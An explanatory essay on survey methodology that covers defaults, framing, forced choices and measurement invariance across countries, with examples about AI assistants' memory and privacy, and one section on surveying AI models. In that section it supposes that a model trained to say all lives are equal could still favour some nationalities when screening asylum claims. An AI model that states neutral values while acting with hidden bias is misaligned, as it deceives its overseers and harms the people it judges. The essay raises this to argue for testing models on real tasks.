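Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the second experiment with 1,920 Americans and found no evidence that the default mattered, though the positive wording again produced more agreement. The default did influence the same people's answers to a hypothetical question about becoming organ donors. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so many may already have known that they wanted more surveys. Defaults probably matter more when people have no settled view. The replication did not repeat the tick-box experiment, which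 produced the widely quoted figures of 48 and 96 percent.

*Reconsidering Privacy Choices*, a study of decisions about consent to data use, found that repeated exposure made defaults more powerful. Telling people explicitly that their decision was reversible increased the effect of privacy-protecting defaults by up to 50 percent, and so did telling them that it was irreversible. If repetition also strengthens the defaults in cookie banners, those defaults could be strongest in the countries where people see the most banners.

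### Selling privacy and buying it

A default can also determine whether people have to pay for privacy or are paid to give it up. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers either an anonymous $10 gift card or a $12 card that would link purchases to their name. Shoppers could swap their card for the other kind. About 52 percent of those given the $10 card kept it rather than give up their privacy for $2. Only about 10 percent of those given the $12 card gave up $2 for privacy.

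Both groups could leave with either card, so if people had a fixed price for privacy, the card they started with should have made no difference. Some shoppers may not have bothered to swap. Others may have felt the loss of something they already had more keenly than an equal gain. Either way, the share of people who value their privacy at $2 or more is about five times as large when they start with the card that protects it.

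The same problem affects the hypothetical company that sells a private AI assistant for $4 a month more than the standard one. If few people buy it, the company learns that few will pay $4 for privacy, but not how many would give up their privacy for a $4 discount if the private assistant were the standard one.

### The dispute over nudges

A nudge is a change to choice architecture that steers people without forbidding any option or changing its price much. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the data to correct for publication bias, journals' tendency to favour positive results, and estimated an average of 0.04.

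The correction can be this large because small studies have to overestimate a small effect to detect it. Suppose a nudge has a true effect of 0.1, and each study tests it on two groups of 50 people. The standard error is about 0.2, so only studies that find an effect of at least 0.39 will be statistically significant. If journals publish only those, the average published effect will be at least 3.9 times the true effect. As independent evidence of this problem, Chandrashekar and colleagues cite a comparison that found larger effects in published papers than in reports from American "nudge units", which test nudges for governments.

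However, neither average is much help in predicting the effect of a particular default. The pooled studies range from reminders to food labels, and an average near zero can include a few large effects among many interventions that do nothing. Automatic enrolment in retirement plans, for instance, more than doubled participation at the companies that Beshears and colleagues studied. To find out how much its own default matters, an AI company would have to start some new users with memory on and others with it off.

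### When a frame changes the comparison

Suppose 40 percent of users in country A and 60 percent in country B share their conversations with an AI company. The company then introduces a new default, and the figures rise to 70 and 90 percent. Both have risen by 30 points, so B is still 20 points ahead.

Now suppose the new default moves the figures to 80 and 65 percent instead. A is now 15 points ahead, so an analyst's conclusion about which country is more willing to share depends on which default the company happened to use. Statisticians call this an interaction between frame and country. In percentage points, its size is:

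interaction = (change in A) − (change in B)

It is 30 − 30 = 0 in the first case and 40 − 5 = 35 in the second.

Both cases occur in real data. *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences of the COVID-19* (Yamada, Ćepulić et al., 2021) reports answers to the disease problem from 42 countries during the first months of the pandemic. The survey asked people to imagine the disease in their own country and randomly assigned them to read about either lives saved or deaths. The table shows the share who chose the certain outcome in three pairs of countries.

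| Pair | Described as lives saved | Described as deaths | What happens to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Lithuania | 74.2% and 62.6% | 40.7% and 30.2% | It survives |
| United Kingdom and Mexico | 69.0% and 59.3% | 37.1% and 37.1% | It disappears |
| Japan and France | 75.1% and 71.0% | 33.8% and 43.8% | It reverses |

A researcher who used only the "lives saved" version would have called the Japanese more cautious than the French, and one who used only the "deaths" version would have said the opposite. More than 2,000 people in each country answered each version, so neither difference is likely to be due to chance. In a formal test on 88,181 people from 47 countries in the same survey, Rachev and colleagues found that the size of the framing effect varied between countries by far more than chance would produce.

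This variation may have causes other than culture. Participants volunteered, mainly through social media and other online appeals, and the Japanese participants were on average 11 years older than the French. The Japanese sample also had a higher proportion of men, but this probably matters little because Rachev and colleagues found framing effects of similar size in women and men. Translation could also be a cause if "will be saved" sounds more final in one language than in another.

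A claim about what people have in common can hold even when comparisons between them are unreliable. In all 42 countries, most people chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved and the gamble when they were described as deaths, though the majority for the certain option in Taiwan was only 50.1 percent. The wording also mattered more than the country. Switching from lives saved to deaths lowered the overall share choosing the certain option by 30 percentage points, while the largest difference between any two countries reading the same version was 25 points.

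Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the analyst measures change. When sharing rises from 40 to 70 percent in country A and from 60 to 90 percent in country B, both gain 30 points. But the odds of sharing become 3.5 times as high in A and 6 times as high in B, so a model based on odds, as many are, will show an interaction. An interaction that reverses which country shares more is more robust, because it remains under any rescaling that keeps larger percentages larger.

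Interactions are also hard to detect in small samples. *Online panels in social science research* compared several online samples on the disease problem and found no significant differences in the framing effect. That is reassuring, but such a result can also mean that the samples were too small to detect a difference. With 500 people in each country and a single wording, a difference between countries has a margin of error of about 6 points. If half of each sample sees each wording, the margin for the interaction is about 12 points, and reducing it to 6 would take four times as many people.

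### Defaults set by law

Researchers can randomly assign the wording of a question, but in everyday life the law often sets the default for a whole population. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe car insurance in two neighbouring American states. Drivers in Pennsylvania had the right to sue for damages after an accident unless they gave it up for a lower premium, and 75 percent kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had to pay extra for the right, and only 20 percent did. Johnson and colleagues report that the default also made a large difference in a questionnaire, so the states' laws, rather than drivers' preferences, probably explain much of the gap.

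Differences in privacy law can make countries with the same preferences appear to differ. When Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2002, European Union rules required consumers to opt in before a company collected their personal information, while the United States had no such general rule and most American websites made people opt out. If Europeans and Americans had identical preferences and responded like the people in the tick-box experiment, 48 percent of Europeans and 96 percent of Americans would have agreed. Surveying more people would not separate their preferences from the effect of the default, because everyone in each place faced the same one. Researchers would have to test both defaults in both places.

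The law may itself be evidence of what people value, if voters wanted a protective default and elected politicians who introduced one. It would be evidence only of the rule they want for everyone.

### Choices without a neutral option

A memory switch has only two positions, whereas a poll can let people say they have no opinion. This difference alone can make people look inconsistent. Suppose that of 100 users, 40 object to the assistant's memory, 20 welcome it and 40 have no opinion. The pollster leaves out those with no opinion and reports that 67 percent object. The 40 objectors turn the memory off, and everyone else leaves it on. Because only 40 percent of users turned it off, many objectors seem to have kept it on, although no user acted against her own view.

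*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018), the best-known cross-cultural study of machine ethics, also lacked a neutral option. In its online game, a self-driving car could not avoid killing someone, and players chose who should die. Each choice was between two outcomes that differed in, for example, the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing the road legally. Millions of people in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions. Awad and colleagues sorted countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, and found that the preference for sparing the young over the old was weakest in the Eastern cluster.

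Players could not say that the car should ignore age. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave people the option of treating everyone equally, and most chose it.

A forced choice can create a difference between countries that agree. Suppose that in both country A and country B, 80 percent of people want the car to ignore age, 12 percent want it to spare the young and 8 percent want it to spare the old. The game makes the 80 percent choose between young and old. If three-quarters of them choose to spare the young in A and half do in B, the results will be 12 + 60 = 72 percent for the young in A and 12 + 40 = 52 percent in B. The 20-point gap comes entirely from how people who want the car to ignore age choose when that option is missing.

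Bigman and Gray's result casts doubt on the idea that the public wants cars to discriminate by age. It doesn't show that forced choices always invent a preference, because people with no leaning would pick each side about equally often. The leaning that a forced choice reveals is still worth knowing if equal treatment is impossible. But engineers can build a car that ignores age, so the Moral Machine game left out a policy that they could adopt and that many people want. To find out whether the three clusters of countries would still appear, researchers would have to offer equal treatment in countries from each cluster. People who rank a fixed set of AI answers are similarly restricted.

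### When the respondent is an AI model

Researchers also give surveys to AI models, often to find out which country's values a model's answers most resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how much the results depend on format. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that Durmus and colleagues assembled. They sometimes reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of an answer's full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher could therefore make a model seem closer to a different country just by reversing the answer scale.

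Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original study made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others, but on a five-point scale it answered "No preference" for every pair.

Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the apparent ranking came largely from the format. But the neutral answer may not predict the model's behaviour any better than the ranking does. Developers train models to avoid offensive statements, so a model could learn to say that all lives are equal while still favouring some nationalities when, for example, it screens asylum claims. Researchers would have to test it on such tasks to find out. Developers have since replaced all five models, and newer ones may be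 more stable.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025) also report in *Alignment Revisited* that minor prompt changes often flip a model's choice, but some of their changes are not minor. In one case, they asked whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then had the model decide whether a car should swerve away from five people and hit two others. A model could accept the first sacrifice and reject the second without contradicting itself. In another case, they asked whether people in general care more about looks than money, then asked the model a different question, which of two people it liked.

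The options offered also affect the apparent gap between what models say they value and what they choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set these values against each other. The researchers used each set of answers to rank the values, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

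When models had to pick a side both when comparing values and in dilemmas, the correlation between their stated and revealed preferences varied widely between models. For one version of Meta's Llama, it was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when that model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the value comparisons but not in the dilemmas, probably because the model no longer had to rank values between which it had only a weak preference. When models could give neutral answers in both tasks, the correlation for many fell to around zero or below. Many had answered so few dilemmas decisively that little was left to rank. Changing where neutral answers are allowed could therefore change whether a researcher reports that a model mostly acts on its stated values.

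Mahajan and colleagues call the choices in the dilemmas revealed preferences, but in a study of people, answers about imagined situations would count as stated preferences.

These findings do not show that people's answers are equally unstable. Khan and colleagues found that people in different countries answered much more like each other than like a model told to answer as someone from a particular country. Even with prompts optimised by software for the task, the average distance between models' and people's answers was almost twice the distance between the answers of people in different countries.

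## How measurement invariance is tested, and whether it is needed

A researcher who suspects that wording distorts a comparison between countries can give different versions of a question to random halves of each sample. Most surveys have only one version of each question, so researchers usually check the pattern of answers for measurement invariance, which means that a set of questions relates to the attitude behind it in the same way in every group. Few scales pass the strictest test across many countries, and methodologists disagree about whether failing it makes the comparisons worthless.

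### The factor model

Suppose a survey measures how concerned people are about privacy when they use AI assistants. Respondents rate four statements from 1 (disagree completely) to 7 (agree completely):

1. "I worry about who can read my conversations with an assistant."
2. "AI companies keep too much information about me."
3. "I would mind if an assistant brought up something I told it last month."
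4. "I think twice before telling an assistant anything personal."

Nobody can observe the concern itself, so researchers call it a construct and infer it from the answers. The factor model describes how the construct produces each answer:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

The loading is how many points the answer rises when concern rises by one unit. The intercept is the predicted answer when concern is zero. It might be higher in one country because the translated statement is easier to agree with, or because a local company recently lost its customers' records. The error covers everything else that affects a person's answer, such as a misreading, and averages zero.

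Because the errors average out, a country's average answer to a question is the question's intercept in that country plus its loading there times the country's average concern. Two countries can therefore have different averages because their people differ in average concern, or because the question has a different intercept or loading in each country.

Researchers distinguish three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

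| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect which construct | The concept, but not any scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Relationships, such as how concern changes with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Averages |

In *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022) stress that the configural level alone does not justify comparing scores. They also describe a fourth level, with equal error variances, which most researchers skip because it does not affect these comparisons. Comparing relationships across countries does not require equal intercepts, because an intercept adds the same amount to everyone's answer in a country and so cancels out when a researcher compares, for example, older and younger people there.

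### Two false differences

Suppose average concern is 4 in both country A and country B, and every loading is 1. The intercepts are all 0 in A, but in B the first two questions have intercepts of 0.5.

| | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |
| Question 2 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 |
| Question 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Question 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
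| Whole scale | 4.00 | 4.25 |

People in B appear to be 0.25 points more concerned, although their actual level of concern is the same. If the survey covers 1,000 people in each country and their scale scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, the margin of error for the difference is about 0.11, so the false result is statistically significant. Surveying more people would shrink the margin of error without removing the false difference.

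We also can't tell from the answers which two questions are at fault. B's averages would be the same if concern there really were 4.5 and the intercepts of questions 3 and 4 were half a point too low.

Unequal loadings can distort how a scale relates to other variables. Suppose that concern rises by 0.4 points with each decade of age in both countries. All the loadings are still 1 in A, but those of questions 3 and 4 are only 0.5 in B. In A, answers to all four questions rise by 0.4 points per decade, and so does the scale. In B, answers to questions 1 and 2 rise by 0.4 but answers to questions 3 and 4 rise by only 0.2, so the scale rises by 0.3. A researcher would wrongly conclude that concern rises less with age in B.

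Unequal loadings can affect averages too, by an amount that depends on how concerned people are. If questions 3 and 4 have an intercept of 2 in B and all the other intercepts are 0, the average is 4 in both countries when concern is 4. If a scandal raises concern to 6 in both countries, the average rises to 6 in A but only to 5.5 in B, because people in B average 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 5 on questions 3 and 4.

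### Running the test

Researchers usually test measurement invariance with multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. They first estimate separate loadings and intercepts for each country and check that the same questions reflect the same construct everywhere. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, and finally the intercepts as well. Each restriction makes the model fit the data a little worse. If the fit becomes much worse, at least one loading or intercept probably differs between countries.

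A chi-square test checks whether the fit has worsened by more than chance would explain, but it is very sensitive to sample size. In the example, forcing the intercepts to be equal adds three restrictions, and the model fails the test if the statistic exceeds 7.8. The statistic averages about 3 plus the number of respondents times the misfit. With a trivial misfit of 0.002, that is 5 in a survey of 1,000 people, where the model usually passes, and 23 in a survey of 10,000, where it almost always fails.

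Researchers therefore rely more on indices of fit. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better a model fits than one that treats the questions as unrelated, and its best possible value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, so lower values are better. In 2007, Chen proposed accepting a restriction if it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01 and raises the RMSEA by no more than 0.015. Some researchers comparing more than ten countries let the CFI fall by up to 0.02 when they require the loadings to be equal across them.

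These thresholds are conventions and do not measure how much a violation matters for a particular comparison. Suppose that in B the intercept of question 1 is half a point too high and that of question 2 is half a point too low. The scale could fail the test even though the errors cancel out and both countries have the correct average. If instead all four intercepts are half a point too high, the scale will pass, because four equal shifts look exactly like a real half-point difference in concern. A habit of agreeing with any statement could have this effect when, as here, all the statements point in the same direction.

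Researchers also make mistakes in running the tests. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* compared the degrees of freedom reported for published tests with those implied by the models the articles described. A model's degrees of freedom are the number of averages, variances and covariances in the data minus the number of quantities the model estimates. About a quarter of the articles had at least one discrepancy, which suggests that some researchers did not test the model they thought they were testing. Finding equal loadings also means little if the starting model is wrong, but the tradition of factor analysis has encouraged researchers to neglect testing whether their models fit at all, according to *Improving measurement-invariance assessments* (2016).

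### When a scale fails

Researchers whose scale fails the invariance test can still compare averages by assuming more. Under partial invariance, they require only two questions to have equal loadings and intercepts across groups, and let the others vary. In the first example, they could assume that questions 3 and 4 are invariant, let the intercepts of questions 1 and 2 vary, and correctly find no difference in concern. But they could just as well assume that questions 1 and 2 are invariant, and wrongly find a difference of half a point. Simulation studies have produced conflicting results about how well the approach works. With many countries, a comparison of Poland with Germany can also depend on different questions from a comparison of Poland with Austria.

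Approximate invariance allows any loading or intercept to differ slightly between countries. In the Bayesian version, researchers assume that these differences cluster around zero, often with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1), so about 95 percent of them should be smaller than 0.2. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, this works well when many small differences cancel out. When one difference is large, the method pulls it towards the average and distorts the estimates for questions that had no such difference.

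Asparouhov and Muthén introduced another method in 2014, called alignment (unrelated to AI alignment). It starts with the model in which every loading and intercept can differ between countries, then finds the country averages that leave the fewest large differences in these values. The penalty for each remaining difference is roughly its square root, so one difference of 0.5 is penalized less than several small ones that add up to 0.5.

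For example, suppose only question 1 has an intercept half a point too high in B. The average answers are 4.5, 4, 4 and 4 in B, and 4 on every question in A.

| How much higher concern is in B | Differences left between intercepts | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One of 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.125, the difference in scale averages | One of 0.375 and three of 0.125 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | Three of 0.5 | 2.12 |

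Alignment correctly selects a difference of 0, which has the lowest penalty. If two questions are half a point too high, as in the original example, differences of 0 and 0.5 have the same penalty (1.41), so the method cannot choose between them. If three are too high, it selects 0.5 and treats the only sound question as faulty.

A common rule of thumb is that alignment works when fewer than 20 percent of the loadings and intercepts differ between countries. Leitgöb and colleagues note that it has worked in simulations where half of them differed. They explain that its success depends on whether the simplest description of the data is also the true one. Researchers can count the differences the method finds, but they cannot check this assumption from the answers alone.

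### How often researchers test

Despite these options, few researchers test for invariance. Of 382 quantitative studies comparing cultures in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology* between 2008 and 2015, only 64 (17 percent) did so, and just 16 of those reported equal loadings and intercepts. Over the same period, four of 106 cross-cultural studies in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* included a test, and none of 31 in *Child Development* did. Some of these 519 studies were experiments or used single questions, for which the standard tests are of little help, but most of those in the first journal were surveys.

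In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues (2023) examined 426 psychology articles with open data. They found 929 comparisons of average scale scores in 96 of the articles. Researchers had tested only 4 percent of these comparisons for invariance, and Maassen and colleagues could not reproduce any of the reported tests. They then ran 174 tests of their own on comparisons with enough data. Only 26 percent reached scalar invariance, and 58 percent failed completely.

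These comparisons included experimental groups and the same people at different times, and were not mainly between countries. The people compared usually share a language and often a university, so scales might do even worse across languages. But if more than half of such ordinary comparisons fail completely, some failures may reflect poorly built scales or overly strict tests rather than groups that understand the questions differently.

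### Welzel's objections and the replies

The political scientist Christian Welzel studies how values such as personal freedom and equality differ between countries, using scales that often fail these tests. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel (2016) replied to criticism from Maksim Rudnev, later one of Leitgöb's co-authors. Welzel complained that methodologists dismiss a scale because its questions do not fit together well, even when its scores are strongly related to everything they should be.

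Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, developed this into a broader criticism, arguing that many failures come from the arithmetic of scales with fixed end points rather than from cultural differences in how people understand the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7 with an average of *m*, the variance cannot exceed (*m* − 1)(7 − *m*). An average of 4 allows a variance of up to 9, but an average of 6.5 allows only 5.5 × 0.5 = 2.75. Where nearly everyone agrees strongly, answers therefore have little room to vary together and loadings tend to be smaller, which can be enough to make a country fail the test.

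Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor analysis has methods for this problem. Researchers can treat the answers as ordered categories, each covering a range of an underlying opinion, instead of as exact quantities. Two people who both tick 7 may then differ in how strongly they agree. This is a good answer when a fair number of people choose other boxes. But if 97 percent tick 7, the data contain little information about how the questions relate, and the result depends heavily on what researchers assume about the opinions of the people who ticked it.

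Welzel and colleagues also question whether the factor model suits values. The model is reflective, meaning it treats an underlying attitude as the cause of the answers, so the answers should be correlated. In a formative measure, the components define the thing being measured and need not be correlated. A person's weekly alcohol consumption, for example, is the total of the beer, wine and spirits they drink, even if beer drinkers rarely drink wine. If a value scale is formative, a test based on correlations between its questions is irrelevant.

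Meuleman and colleagues respond that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason to treat values as formative, and ignore how hard formative measures are to validate. The dispute matters for AI surveys because they could plausibly use both kinds of measure. A count of the privacy settings a person has changed is formative. A scale of concern, such as the four statements above, is reflective, because a person's concern presumably leads her to agree with the statements.

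Welzel and colleagues also point out that random errors cancel out in country averages. But differences between intercepts do not necessarily cancel out, and the false difference of 0.25 points in the first example would remain however many people took part.

Welzel and colleagues' main proposal is to judge a scale by its links to other variables. If theory predicts that a value should be more common in richer or more democratic countries, and the country averages show this pattern, they consider the scale sound whether or not it passes a test of invariance. Meuleman and colleagues object that this is circular, because correlating country averages with other variables already assumes that the averages are comparable.

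Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, agree that applying factor analysis mechanically can mislead, but add that biased results may also fit a theory. Suppose the true level of concern about AI is 4 in each of four countries, where 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of people are online. If the translations add 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, measured concern will correlate perfectly with internet access. A researcher who expected people to worry more as they go online would take this as confirmation.

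Fischer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about whether homosexuality is acceptable. Most people in Libya firmly say it is not. Same-sex relationships are illegal there, so respondents may be unwilling to approve of them publicly, and their answers may exaggerate their private disapproval. *Against the Mainstream* (Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, 2023) defends the question as a good way to tell repressive cultures from tolerant ones, and counts the law as part of what makes a culture repressive. The two sides are partly measuring different things. The answers are good evidence of what Libyans can say in public, but weaker evidence of what they would want to read in a private conversation with an AI assistant.

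### Validating a scale by what it predicts

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the demand for invariance to tests used to select individuals, such as applicants for a job or a university. Fairness in these tests requires removing any effect of an applicant's background that is unrelated to ability. Researchers who compare societies are often interested in those effects, so Kusano and colleagues think the requirement is usually inappropriate for such comparisons.

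Kusano and colleagues use the example of an eight-question scale of how fair people consider their own society, with data from 30 countries. Earlier researchers had concluded that the scale's averages were not comparable. When Kusano and colleagues grouped the countries by how much answers varied, the scale fitted poorly in the group where people agreed most, which included Serbia, Lebanon and Greece. The fit was acceptable only in a group with widely varying answers, which included the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia. This pattern supports the argument about fixed end points.

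They then compared the original scores with scores adjusted by alignment. In the original scores, people in better-governed countries generally rated their societies as fairer, with a correlation of 0.60 between the scores and an index of governance. Alignment shrank the standard deviation between countries from 0.70 to 0.14 and weakened the correlations with governance and social mobility. It also moved Türkiye, Serbia and Greece, which had some of the lowest original scores, slightly above India, which had one of the highest. Kusano and colleagues conclude that the adjustment removed real differences.

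The comparison is a harsh test of alignment, though, because the method classified 52 percent of the loadings and intercepts as different between countries, far above the rule-of-thumb limit of 20 percent. Its poor performance here shows what can happen when researchers use it outside the conditions it was designed for, but does not by itself show that the unadjusted scores are right.

A 2026 commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that invariance should not decide whether researchers may make a comparison, but disputes the alternative. In a simulation designed to resemble the 30-country data, differences in intercepts usually weakened the correlations between country scores and outside indices and made them less stable. Bias inflated the correlations when it ran in the same direction as the construct and hid them when it ran in the opposite direction. Kusano and colleagues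 had adjusted for the average age and share of women in each sample, but the commentary argues that adjusting the total score does not remove bias from individual questions.

A simulation can show that bias could produce a correlation like the one with governance, but not that it did. The most obvious biases here would probably have weakened the correlation, because they would raise scores where governance is poor. People who are afraid to criticise a bad government would rate their society as fairer than they think it is. Students from wealthy families, who may be overrepresented in samples from poorer countries, might also give higher ratings. The correlation is therefore reasonable evidence that the scale measures something real about these societies.

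The correlation of 0.60 across 30 countries is much weaker evidence about any particular pair of countries than about the general tendency. It leaves 64 percent of the variance between countries unexplained, and India's high score shows how far one country can depart from the pattern. An AI company that wants to know whether attitudes differ between two of its markets therefore needs more evidence.

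### Averages and aligned scores in 39 countries

Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, tested how much the choice of method matters in practice, using data from the European Social Survey, which interviewed 546,954 people in 39 countries between 2002 and 2024. Three questions measured trust in other people, and three measured trust in parliament, politicians and the legal system. By Chen's thresholds, the data gave some support for equal loadings across countries but none for equal intercepts, so a strict methodologist would not have compared the countries' averages.

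Bratt calculated each country's score both as a plain average of the answers and by alignment. In each round of the survey, the two sets of scores were almost identical, correlating at 0.994 or higher for trust in other people and 0.983 or higher for political trust. But the plain averages had margins of error that were too narrow, at least compared with those from alignment. In the first round, the 95 percent confidence intervals for political trust overlapped for 5.8 percent of pairs of countries with plain averages and 9.8 percent with alignment.

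The two methods gave less similar results for changes over time within some countries. For political trust, their results correlated at 0.90 in the United Kingdom but only 0.79 in Belgium. Bratt therefore recommends using plain averages to describe countries, after checking them against a more advanced method, but advises against using them to analyse individuals.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust fell sharply in those countries and recovered when interviewers returned, while countries that kept interviewers had no such drop. People probably express more trust when talking to an interviewer, so the two groups of countries were not comparable in that round. Yet the alignment method found fewer differences in that round than in the rounds before and after.

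| Share of loadings and intercepts that differed | Round 9 | Round 10 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in other people | 7.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| Political trust | 27.1% | 18.3% | 23.0% |

The factor model suggests why. If having no interviewer lowered the answers to all three questions by similar amounts, the shift would look like a real fall in trust. This result is strong evidence against Leitgöb and colleagues' claim that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared".

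Bratt's high correlations between plain averages and aligned scores don't prove that either is accurate, because a shift that affects every question can make both wrong by the same amount. The European Social Survey is also sampled with unusual care, so agreement this close may be less common in online surveys of AI users.

### What each side would accept

Judging by their arguments, the participants would look for different evidence before trusting a difference between two countries' averages.

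| Position | Evidence that the averages are comparable | Evidence that they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Meuleman and colleagues | Equal loadings and intercepts, at least for some questions or approximately | Large differences in loadings or intercepts that the model does not account for |
| Welzel and colleagues; Kusano and colleagues | Expected correlations with independent measures of the countries | No such correlations, or correlations that a flaw in the survey explains |
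| *The mismeasure of comparability* | A model of what causes the questions to work differently, with those causes taken into account | Correlations that a plausible bias could also produce |
| Bratt | Close agreement between plain averages and aligned scores, and the same survey method in each country | Disagreement between the scores, as in Belgium, or a change of method in some countries |

A test of invariance is most useful for finding individual questions that work differently across groups. If question 2 has a higher intercept in B, the cause might be a bad translation, which researchers should correct, or a recent data leak, which may be part of why people there are concerned. The statistics are the same in both cases, so to find the cause, researchers can ask bilingual people to compare the translations, or ask respondents in B what the statement made them think of.

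Researchers need evidence from outside the answers to detect a shift that affects every question. For instance, they could randomly assign some people in each country to an interviewer and others to an online form, or include statements worded in the opposite direction.

Many published results about AI, such as the share of people who trust chatbots, come from single questions. These cannot be tested for invariance, because there is no way to tell how much of a single average comes from the intercept and how much from the attitude. Even three questions are too few to check the basic model, because a model with one construct and three questions normally fits any data perfectly. Bratt avoided this problem by analysing the two kinds of trust together. A polling firm that wanted to test its questions about an assistant's memory would need to ask at least four of them in every country.

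## Which reported differences between countries survive testing

In 2015, Twitter users in Singapore were about seven times as likely as those in Russia to keep their accounts private. More recently, AI models' answers to opinion questions have matched the views of Swedes better than those of Bulgarians. Researchers have fairly good evidence for both differences but much weaker evidence that national culture causes them. Some popular scales of attitudes and values support only a few of the comparisons people use them to make.

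### Privacy concern in 38 countries

*International Differences in Information Privacy Concerns* (Bellman, Johnson and colleagues, 2004) analysed survey data from 1998 and 1999 on 534 internet users in 38 countries. Participants rated 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements covered four worries: that websites collect too much personal information, use it for new purposes without permission, fail to keep intruders out, and hold inaccurate records.

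To check that the questions worked similarly across borders, Bellman and colleagues compared 195 Americans with 140 people from other countries who had similar demographics and internet use. The same four-part structure fitted both groups acceptably, and the researchers concluded that both groups interpreted the statements in the same way. However, the reported fit establishes only configural invariance, the lowest level, and does not show that the loadings or intercepts were equal. The 140 people also came from many countries, so a statement could have worked differently in Germany and Singapore, for example, without affecting the result.

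Both groups worried most about websites using their information without permission and least about mistakes. This similarity is fairly reliable. All 15 statements expressed concern, so a habit of agreeing would raise all four averages but leave their order much the same.

The averages are harder to interpret. The international group scored 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the Americans on three of the four worries, which could reflect greater concern or a greater tendency to agree with statements in general.

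In the full sample, overall concern did not differ significantly between countries with different cultures or privacy laws. However, the researchers looked for people abroad who resembled their American participants, and they did not translate the questions. Both choices probably made the countries look more alike than their populations were.

Sometimes a scale fails even at the configural level. Farzand, Farooq and colleagues (2025), in *When Scales Fail to Measure Up*, gave the Privacy-Defensive Behaviour Scale to a representative sample of 8,140 people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The scale had low reliability, and its questions did not group together as they had in the original research, so its scores cannot show which country has the most cautious users or whether caution rises with education in the same way in each.

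The separate questions could still be informative, because protective actions might be only weakly correlated even where people answer accurately. Someone who never posts photographs, for example, has none to delete. Researchers could report how many people take each action without adding them into a single score.

### Laws and cultures

Bellman and colleagues also tested whether cultural values or privacy laws explained the differences they found on particular questions. For culture, they used the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's country scores for individualism, power distance (how far people accept unequal power), masculinity (an emphasis on achievement and material success over caring relationships) and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguous situations). They gave each participant their country's scores, so even a very individualistic Guatemalan counted as a collectivist.

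They then sorted the countries by type of privacy law. The table shows average answers on the 1-to-7 scale, adjusted for culture scores, age, gender, education, internet experience and question order.

| Privacy law | Participants | Overall concern | Worry about errors in records | Worry about the security of online transactions | Desire for more regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (14 countries, including Brazil, China and India) | 25 | 5.75 | 5.45 | 6.01 | 4.85 |
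| For some sectors only (United States and Japan) | 199 | 5.44 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 3.36 |
| General (22 countries, mostly in Europe) | 310 | 5.73 | 5.15 | 4.59 | 5.17 |

Several culture scores predicted particular privacy concerns, but most of these relationships disappeared once the researchers took the law into account. They concluded that a manager who knows which kind of law a country has can generally adapt a privacy policy without studying the country's culture.

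The sample is too lopsided to support that advice. At least 195 of the 199 people in the middle row were American, so anything else that sets Americans apart could explain the row's low figures. The top row has only 25 people from 14 countries, fewer than two per country.

The 1.81-point gap in desire for more regulation also depends on the statistical adjustment. Without that adjustment, the strength of a country's law correlated only weakly (0.18) with the desire for more regulation. Americans probably did want less regulation than Europeans, but the gap in the table may be too large.

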